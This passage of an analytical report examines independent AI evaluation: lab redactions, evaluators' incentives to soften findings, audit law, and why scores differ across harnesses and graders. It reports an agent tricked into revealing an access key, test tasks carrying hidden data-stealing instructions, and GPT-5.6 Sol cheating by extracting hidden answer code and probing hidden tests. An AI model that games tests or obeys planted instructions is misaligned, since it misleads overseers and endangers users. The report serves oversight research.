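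The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on less well-defined work. The earlier growth rate may also have been unusually low, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. But METR may have underestimated the acceleration if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

#### What the redactions removed

According to METR's statement on the redactions, reprinted in German in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

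Readers can check some of the argument about speed by comparing the index with public benchmarks, and they know the estimate's margin of error. But the argument depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still support the view that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, a released model, had given an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR attributed its own higher figure of 1.9 to the data from newer, unreleased models. The difference is small compared with the margin of error, so access to these models did more to support the finding than to change its size.

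The explanation for the speed-up and the prospects for further acceleration are harder to check. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it reported that its view of these obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it was not confident in its current view. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of these obstacles, so readers have less information to judge by than METR did.

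METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. This makes the redactions a greater loss to readers, because other experts might have interpreted the evidence differently. If the evidence had clearly supported one conclusion, most competent readers would have agreed with METR, and they would have lost little by relying on its judgment.

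In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading her colleagues' November report and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. Anthropic promised its own analysis of where it stands against its safety policy.

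#### Anthropic's defence

McCandlish accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the danger METR had warned about. He also said that METR had complete independence to reach its conclusions and that many of them matched his own.

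The argument that publishing details could give competitors a roadmap is plausible. A competitor can do little with the news that Anthropic's progress has doubled, but might gain a lot from knowing which methods caused it. Unfortunately, readers need much the same details to judge whether METR has explained the acceleration correctly.

Of McCandlish's two reasons, protecting a trade secret mainly benefits Anthropic, while slowing a dangerous race would benefit everyone. Anthropic could remove the same paragraph for either reason, so readers can't tell how much of the missing evidence should be withheld in the public interest.

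METR replies that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions of this importance. Its disclosures let readers see which conclusions rest on missing evidence, but don't give them a way to test METR's judgement. Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

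The third tier's narrower redaction rights could lead to more informative reports, but much will depend on how Anthropic interprets "model architecture". A training method that speeds up research is not obviously part of a model's architecture, but Anthropic would have the same commercial reason to keep it secret. METR's right to object in public would matter most in a case like this.

### Evaluators hold secrets too

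Labs also have a legitimate reason to be cautious, since every outsider who learns a secret might leak it. An evaluator that works with several competing labs may know their release dates, training methods and internal incidents.

In February 2026 METR (2026) described how it tries to protect confidential information. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels. When a lab gives it access to an unreleased model, METR assigns the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff call the developer "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is. Only the researchers involved in an evaluation can see the model's answers. New staff practise responding to awkward questions in mock interviews.

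The policy also warns about less obvious leaks. The name of a calendar event can appear on the screen outside a meeting room. A researcher who bets on a public prediction market may reveal inside knowledge. Honest denials can also reveal information. If METR staff said that they had no access to models from three of four labs and declined to comment on the fourth, listeners could guess that they had access to the fourth lab's models.

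These rules limit what METR's staff can tell the public. They may comment on a lab using only public information. Outside official communications, METR also asks them to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no lab has a model close to a certain ability. A researcher who had seen something worrying could therefore not simply mention it in an interview. As evaluators hold more secrets, the public depends more on their formal reports, which are subject to the labs' redaction rights.

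#### Two near misses at METR

METR (2026) disclosed two security failures that occurred that spring despite careful rules. It believes neither gave outsiders access to sensitive information.

In March a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that was supposed to require a Google login. The researcher had used AI to write the application, and a flaw in it disabled the login without warning. An attacker found the server and got one of the agents to hand over the key that gave METR access to a developer's public models by asking for it. Over three weeks the attacker used computing credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its own tests often use large volumes of credits and produce strange errors. The developer had supplied the credits for free, so METR received no unexpected bill, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key.

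In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models began probing METR's systems and trying to trick its staff into revealing login details. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through a public website for reading test transcripts. The database was supposed to cover only less sensitive models, but someone had mistakenly included data from sensitive ones. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The attackers had also probed that part of the website, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken any non-public data.

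METR had nothing to gain from exposing the data, so these were failures of care and communication. Better security can reduce them. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems and added alerts for unusual use of its keys. But as with Mercor, the labs would bear much of the harm from a leak, so they have reason to ask for stricter security than an evaluator might pay for on its own.

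Employee-like access changes this risk because METR's embedded staff use hardware supplied by Anthropic. This should keep more of the data on Anthropic's systems, where mistakes on METR's systems would not expose it. The hardware could also let Anthropic see which documents the evaluators open and whom they contact, unless the two organisations agree on limits.

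## Does an evaluator's dependence on the lab change its findings?

A lab that dislikes an evaluator's report can choose a different evaluator next time. This gives the evaluator a reason to soften its findings, which it can do without stating anything false, for example by calling a serious weakness minor.

### When softening pays

Let *V* be the value to the evaluator of its next engagement with the lab, and *q* the probability that a candid report costs it that engagement. Let *d* be the probability that somebody discovers a softened report, and *L* what the evaluator then loses in reputation and other work. A candid evaluator can expect (1 − *q*)*V*. One that softens its report keeps the engagement but risks discovery, which leaves *V* − *dL* on average. Softening therefore pays when

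*qV* > *dL*.

For example, suppose an evaluator's next engagement is worth $2 million, and being caught softening its findings would cost it $5 million. If reporting candidly carries a 50% chance of losing the engagement, softening saves the evaluator $1 million on average. With a 10% chance of being caught, the expected cost of softening is only $0.5 million, so softening is more profitable. If somebody re-checked enough reports to raise that chance to 30%, the expected cost would be $1.5 million and candour would be more profitable. The break-even point is a 20% chance of being caught.

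Many evaluators would resist the temptation to soften their findings, but a lab can still get a favourable report by choosing which evaluator to hire. If three evaluators would honestly judge the same evidence as showing low, moderate and high risk, the lab can hire the one who would judge the risk to be low. An investigator looking for dishonesty would find none, because the evaluator reported its honest judgement.

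### The Gujarat experiment

The best causal evidence comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private firm to do its audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system.

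Under the old system, the regulator certified auditors, could withdraw certification for inaccurate reports, and let a firm audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, but it did little to check auditors' work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

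The sample consisted of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system for two years and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plants.
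4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors at those plants had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors tended to report readings just below the limit, perhaps because a plant that passed by a wide margin would have looked suspicious.

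The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Attracting better auditors doesn't explain all of the improvement, because audit firms working under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one than under the old.

Plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. These had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few plants under the old system had extremely high readings. Capping those readings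 lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Random assignment and central payment reduced *q*, because a plant could no longer dismiss an auditor for a bad report. The re-checks raised *d*, and linking pay to accuracy raised *L*. The researchers tested all four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Auditors reported noticeably more pollution as soon as the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. With re-checks alone, for example, plants would still choose their auditors, so auditors would still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

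### What carries over to AI

Labs, like the plants in Gujarat, usually choose who examines them, and they pay some of their evaluators, so evaluators have a similar incentive to soften their reports. But AI evaluation lacks part of what made the Gujarat system work.

AI has no settled measurement of how dangerous a model is, whereas in Gujarat two teams could sample the same wastewater by the same standard method. If one evaluator finds that a model can break into 30 of 100 test networks and another finds 45, the first may have softened its report, but it may also have had less time or a weaker harness. A re-check can confirm that an evaluator ran the tests it described and scored them correctly, but not that it tried hard enough or that "low risk" was a fair summary. This keeps *d* low for the most important judgements. A regulator that punished every disagreement would also punish honest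 evaluators.

Credit ratings, like AI evaluations, depend heavily on judgement. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake, as the softening condition predicts for a larger *V*. The study was not an experiment, so it is weaker evidence about causes than the Gujarat experiment.

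Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign them at random, with 42 firms taking part in the first year, whereas few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Having few evaluators may make each one's reputation more valuable, but Duflo and colleagues cite recent US history as evidence that even very concentrated markets need oversight to keep reports reliable.

Accurate reports reduced pollution because the regulator could punish the worst plants. An accurate report on a dangerous model will have less effect if nobody has the power or the will to act on it.

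### How evaluators depend on labs

#### Fees and free access

An evaluation company that charges labs for its work, such as Irregular, is in much the same position as a Gujarat auditor. *V* depends on how many other customers the company has. Losing a lab would hurt a company that earns half its income from that lab much more than one that earns 5%.

METR avoids this form of dependence. It takes no compensation for its evaluations and risk assessments and has not accepted funding from AI companies. Most of its work is paid for by donors, including foundations, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR also refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its summary of this rule doesn't mention former employees, who may still own shares in a lab.

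But METR accepts large numbers of free tokens from the labs and uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. An attacker used roughly $600,000 of credits in three weeks, which gives an idea of their value. With enough donations, METR could buy the same use of public models, but not access to unreleased models or to the reasoning that labs hide from customers. For METR, *V* therefore consists mainly of future access.

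How much *q* matters then depends on what the lab has promised. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR described its work with labs as informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements with access commitments. A lab could end such a pilot without breaking a promise. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that METR staff would work inside the company. The announcement makes it harder for Anthropic to withdraw access quietly, because the public would notice if the staff left.

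#### Jobs and shares

Individual researchers can have reasons to please a lab even if their employer doesn't. METR hires people who might otherwise work at frontier labs, and its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it has to compete with the labs' rapidly rising pay. A researcher who hopes to join a lab may not want to embarrass it. The job is part of that researcher's own *V*, and a ban on payments to the evaluator does not remove that incentive.

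Owning shares in a lab creates a more direct conflict. If an evaluator's employee owns $1 million of a lab's shares, and a bad report would reduce their price by 10%, publishing that report would cost the employee $100,000, even if the lab is certain to hire the evaluator again. A similar problem arises when a lab owns part of an evaluator, because the lab may be able to influence who runs the evaluator and which projects it takes on.

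Barnes acknowledges that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in the reports they affect. Readers who know about a conflict can be more careful, but the evaluator still has as much to lose from candour. Confidentiality can also limit disclosure. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), the rules protecting labs' secrets also cover information about METR's funding and its relationships with labs, some of which may be too sensitive to publish.

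### Evidence of bias in AI evaluations

METR admitted that its need for good relations influenced what it left out of its report on four labs, though it stood by its conclusions. This is the most direct evidence that dependence has affected an AI evaluation. Unlike the Gujarat re-checks, it doesn't measure bias, because no independent team repeated the assessment.

Comparing METR's reports with one another wouldn't show whether dependence on a lab changes an evaluator's findings. METR's website lists 15 model evaluation reports, 12 made in partnership with developers and three made without any company involvement. Those three all cover models from two Chinese families, DeepSeek and Qwen. If they were harsher or milder than the rest, the reason could be the models themselves or METR's lack of access to non-public information.

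A better study would randomly assign evaluators to two groups and give them all the same model and documents. After reading the reports, the lab would decide whether to rehire each evaluator in the first group, while an independent body would decide for the second. If the first group wrote systematically milder reports, dependence would be the likely cause, even without a settled measure of the true risk. Such a study would be hard to arrange with a real frontier model because the lab would have to share confidential material with many more outsiders than usual.

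### Why labs want to choose

A lab might choose its own evaluator because it wants a lenient report, but it might also want to avoid leaks. An evaluator that a regulator assigned at random might protect secrets less carefully than METR does.

Illinois legislators accepted this concern when they wrote rules for auditors. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official version from before the governor signed it, lets a lab restrict auditors' note-taking and copying and require them to read documents on its premises.

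Labs also need expertise at short notice. An evaluator that already knows a lab's systems can start testing as soon as a model is ready, while a newcomer might spend the first weeks learning how to use them. This is a good reason to keep an evaluator for several years, though a longer relationship also makes *V* larger.

A lab that wants to fix its models has a reason to choose a demanding evaluator. It benefits from hearing about a weakness before release but may lose customers if the public hears about it too. The lab may therefore want the evaluator to be frank with it but say less publicly. This helps explain why researchers and evaluators are concerned, as CNA reported in October 2026, that leading labs could have too much influence over independent reviews.

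### Changing the incentives

Policymakers can change who selects the evaluator, what it has to lose, or how likely somebody is to discover a softened report.

| Remedy | Who chooses the evaluator | Effect on *q* and *V* | Effect on *d* and *L* |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The lab | Little | Could raise *d* if labs agree on common standards |
| Illinois SB 315 | The lab | Bans payment by result but lets the lab change auditors | Keeps records that could expose a softened report later |
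| Register of auditors | The lab | Little | Raises *L* if removal from the register ends an auditor's work |
| State institute | The government | Removes the fee, but access may still depend on the lab | Allows checks on other evaluators |
| Pooled fees with assignment | An independent body | Removes the lab's control over fees and selection | Raises *d* only if someone re-checks the work |

#### The White House Accord

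On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of control: technical monitoring, an internal team to check it, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

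Business Standard's *US AI accord* says that the agreement does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or require a single testing method. A company can therefore still replace an evaluator whose report it dislikes. The board committee may help, because it receives the outside evaluator's reports and oversees repairs. It would help more if it also hired the evaluator, because managers then couldn't end the contract themselves. But the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) does not give it that task.

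The companies also promised to meet to set standards and best practices. Common standards could make softened reports easier to recognise, but the companies would be writing the standards for their own audits. The Accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law later.

#### Illinois SB 315

Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) reports that SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July, made Illinois the first US state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. From 2028, the requirement will cover companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

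The developer chooses and may pay the auditor, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that it may not make any payment depend on the audit's results. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, such as shares. These rules address the most obvious conflicts, but a lab could still pay this year's fee in full after a critical report and then hire a different auditor next year. The ban on payment by result therefore leaves much of *qV* in place.

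The engrossed text also has provisions that could raise *d* and *L*. The auditor must describe its method and its staff's conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The lab must keep an unredacted copy while it offers the model and for five years afterwards. If the model later causes a disaster, investigators could compare that copy with what the lab knew at the time. The auditor would then be more likely to face consequences for a softened report, but only after the harm was done.

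The auditor has to judge whether the developer complied with the law and with its own published safety framework. This partly avoids the problem of having no settled measurement. If the developer promises in its framework to run a particular test before every release, a second auditor can check whether it did. But developers write their own frameworks, so one with a weak framework could pass the audit while releasing a dangerous model.

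TechNet, an industry group, objected that the law requires auditors to make very subjective decisions without national standards or certification. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, likewise argues that the law requires a profession that does not exist. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, replied that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could do the work. A large accounting firm has many other clients, so losing one lab would matter less to it, and it could lose much more in a scandal. But it might also sell the lab other services, which would make *V* larger again. US law limits which other services financial auditors may sell to the companies they audit, and AI auditors could face a similar limit.

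#### Registers and rotation

California legislators introduced AB 1405 in 2025 to create a state register of AI auditors. A register makes it easier to see who does this work, and if the state can remove dishonest auditors, it also raises *L*. But Gujarat certified its auditors and could withdraw certification, and false reports were still common because few people checked them. In the example at the start of this section, doubling *L* to $10 million would not deter an evaluator who was sure nobody would discover the softening.

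Mandatory rotation would reduce *V*, since an evaluator that must soon leave the lab has less to lose. This may not be enough, because under Gujarat's limit of three years in a row, auditors could still use a reputation for leniency to attract other plants. With only a few labs and evaluators, rotation might also pair them with the same partners again after a short break.

#### State institutes

A government institute doesn't need fees from the labs, but it may need their cooperation. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes an order of 2 June 2026 that established a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release in the United States. An institute that relies on voluntary access has a reason to avoid offending labs, even if the government pays its whole budget. Legal powers to demand access would remove that reason. A government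 institute could still be biased, for example if its government wanted domestic companies to release models before foreign competitors did.

#### Pooled fees and assignment

In a system closer to the one in Gujarat, labs would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would use it to hire and assign evaluators. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that their system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced about $7,300 in benefits. A frontier evaluation costs far more, and nobody can give a comparable figure for the harm it prevents.

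The independent body could assign each evaluator to a lab for several years, so that evaluators wouldn't have to learn another lab's systems every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for auditors who face the same problem. The body could also let a lab reject an evaluator for specific security reasons, but the lab would have to explain them. Otherwise, it could keep rejecting evaluators until it got a lenient one.

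Such a system would also have to guarantee access. Otherwise a lab could give helpful answers and early access to evaluators it liked, and give the others only what the rules required. The lab could not threaten an assigned evaluator's fee, but it could still withhold information the evaluator needed to do good work.

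## Do different organisations get the same result from the same test?

Repeating an evaluation can expose a softened report only if two honest evaluators would get much the same result, and often they wouldn't. Two organisations may give a model the same questions but run it with different software, allow it different amounts of computing power or mark its answers differently, and each of these can change the score.

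### What has to match

Agreed rules for comparing results are recent. In July 2026 a network of government AI institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers most of the conditions in this table:

| Condition | How a mismatch can change the result |
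|---|---|
| Model version | The lab may have updated the model between the two tests |
| Hosting | One provider may compress the model or let it read less text at once |
| Safeguards | A refusal can look like a lack of ability |
| Harness | The software decides what the model remembers and which tools it has |
| Reasoning effort and token budget | A model that runs out of tokens fails tasks it might have finished |
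| Number of attempts | The best of several attempts beats a single one |
| Scoring | Two graders may judge the same answer differently |
| Language | A translation can make a task harder or break a tool |
| Cheating | One evaluator may count it as a failure and another as a success |

Small differences in method, such as the number of attempts allowed, can change a score considerably. A model with a 50% chance of solving each task would score 50% with one attempt and 98% with the best of six. Real models gain less, because they fail some tasks on every attempt. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Counting its best attempt at each task would therefore raise its score from about half to about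 two-thirds.

Some variation remains even when all the settings match. Evaluators can reduce the randomness of a model's answers by setting its "temperature" to zero, but the answers may still vary, for example because of how the provider groups requests from different customers.

NAAIMES recommends that evaluators always use the same scoring rules when comparing models, but gives them more freedom in choosing prompts. Evaluators who want to compare how two models respond to a particular prompt have to give both the same one. But to find the most that each model can do, they should use a prompt that suits it, since a model may fail only because of how the prompt was worded.

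### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the ARC Prize Foundation published on the day OpenAI released the model, gives a best score of 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarised the conversation when it grew too long. A person would have a similar advantage if they remembered why they had made their earlier moves instead of relying on a few notes.

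The two best scores also came from different levels of reasoning effort, so the fairest comparison is along each row:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness changed the score by about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Astra scored higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the best run compared with $26,000.

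OpenAI had complained about the official harness five weeks earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

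The Standard score shows how models from different companies compare when all of them use the same simple interface. The adapter score is a better guide to what a customer can expect, because OpenAI's own products retain reasoning and summarise long conversations. OpenAI fairly points out that identical settings aren't necessarily neutral, since a harness that removes something a model learned to rely on will lower that model's score more than others'. But if each lab supplies its own harness, a difference in score may come from the harness rather than the model. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them.

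Readers can still lose track of which harness produced a score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, including in TNW's own coverage, although the two scores came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%, a large improvement but well short of a perfect score.

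A different harness doesn't always change the result. In February, METR (2026) compared its own simple harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, the programming tools Anthropic and OpenAI designed for their models, and found no statistically significant difference for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code barely changed the result either. The ARC-AGI-3 gap may be so much larger because the Standard harness took away the model's memory of its own reasoning, which matters a great deal in a game the player has to learn by playing.

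METR's researcher also found that the scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. An evaluator who hadn't read the failed attempts would have blamed the model.

### Three results from the same runs

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do by how long they would take a skilled person. METR times experts on most of the tasks, then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half.

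In June 2026 METR (2026) calculated three such horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy to improve the result. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and on another it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

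Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, succeeding honestly three times, failing honestly three times and cheating four times. Its success rate is 30% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those runs, and 70% if the evaluator counts cheating as success. A time horizon can magnify such differences. A strong model solves nearly all the short tasks, so its results on a few long ones determine where its success curve falls to 50%. If the model appears to succeed on most of those too, the curve reaches 50% only at lengths for which METR has no tasks. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

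METR normally counts cheating as failure. The resulting figure, 11.3 hours, is the most useful of the three for someone who needs work done within the rules. But it may underestimate the model's skill, because the model might have been able to solve the tasks it cheated on honestly.

Discarding the runs avoids that problem, but it left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks. If a model cheats mainly on tasks it can't otherwise solve, the remaining runs will also make it look more capable than it is.

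The figure of over 270 hours shows how high the model can score when the test has loopholes. It is a poor guide to the work the model can do, because finding a file with the answer takes about the same skill whether the task would take a person an hour or a month. For someone assessing risk, the cheating itself may matter more than any of the three horizons.

METR considered none of the figures robust. It concluded from the long-term trend and other test results from OpenAI that the model was not significantly ahead of other leading models. A second evaluator who followed the same rule could also get a different figure, because the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and reviewers may miss some cases.

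The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Chance also affects the estimates. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so two evaluators could report 3 hours and 10 hours for the same model without either making a mistake.

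### The institutes' joint tests

Governments founded NAAIMES in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The members agreed on the new name and a stronger focus on measurement after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

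The network held its first joint testing exercise in the month it was founded. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models followed safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Its first results appeared in July 2025. The full report, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), lists participants from every member except the United States. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity.

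For the fraud and leakage tests, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful. In others the request was harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to steal data, or the agent could reveal a secret by mistake. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not affect real accounts.

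Model A, the larger of the report's two unnamed models, behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and Model B in 14% to 35%. English had a slight advantage overall, but only because of Model A.

#### Disagreement over the same transcripts

Two other models judged each agent's behaviour, and people then judged it independently. The first model disagreed with the people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the second in 23% to 41%. The model judges were usually more lenient. In one task the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the model judges classified the request as harmless. In other tasks an agent began something harmful and then stopped to ask a question. People counted this as a failure, but the model judges sometimes passed it because the agent hadn't finished.

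Such disagreement can change the headline result substantially. Suppose people pass 46 out of 100 attempts, and a judge disagrees with them on 20, passing 17 that they failed and failing 3 that they passed. The pass rate would then be 60% instead of 46%. A second organisation that relied on this judge would conclude that the agent was much safer, although both organisations had examined the same behaviour.

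People also disagreed with one another, for example over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some were more willing than others to mark an attempt as impossible to assess.

Translation caused other differences. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool that looked it up, the tool could fail. The agent's result in that language then partly reflected the quality of the translation.

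These were mostly failures of coordination between parties that wanted the same result, and the institutes could reduce them by agreeing on more details in advance. After the second exercise, they had already switched from one judge to two, kept the judges' verdicts separate so that these wouldn't influence people, and recorded more about the quality of each answer. After the third, they recommended agreeing early on how to score ambiguous tasks, making simulated tools behave more like real ones, and testing the judges' instructions before relying on them.

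The exercise is weaker evidence about whether institutes would get the same result by running the test separately, because Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests itself and sent the transcripts to the others. Each reported result also came from a single run, although South Korea ran a variation with a different temperature and found no significant effect on safety. In the cybersecurity part, three members ran the tests, including the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

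Singapore and South Korea have also jointly tested whether agents leak data during 12 realistic office and customer service tasks. Singapore AISI reports that an agent could complete a task and still mishandle the data. If one organisation scored completion and another scored safety, they could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same run.

The network's 2026 guidance deals mainly with questions and answers that software can score. It refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to testing agents, which are among the hardest cases. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that members will give agents particular attention in further guidance.

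### When two labs tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their own alignment tests on each other's public models, and both published their findings that August. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its models so that the other could observe how the models themselves behaved.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In its tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more and made more mistakes. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found that o3 generally behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with simulated misuse.

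The results on factual accuracy show why a single score can mislead. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 27 right, while another answers 95 and gets 60 right. The second gives more correct answers, but it also gives 35 wrong ones, while the first gives only 3. Which model is better depends on how much more harm a wrong answer does than no answer.

Both companies warned against treating the results as exact comparisons, because each knew its own models better and had different access to the other's. A neutral tester can face the same difficulty. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested three Anthropic models and OpenAI's GPT-5 for signs that they would sabotage safety research, but had full access only to the Anthropic models' reasoning. A model whose reasoning reveals a bad intention may look worse than one whose reasoning is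 hidden, just because the testers could see more.

### Favourable settings and familiar tests

A lab can report an honest result and still mislead readers by choosing the test settings that favour it most. OpenAI reported Astra's 99.9% score on its launch page, and had earlier recommended that people compare models using tests run with its preferred settings. Those settings reflect how customers use its models, but they also produce the higher score.

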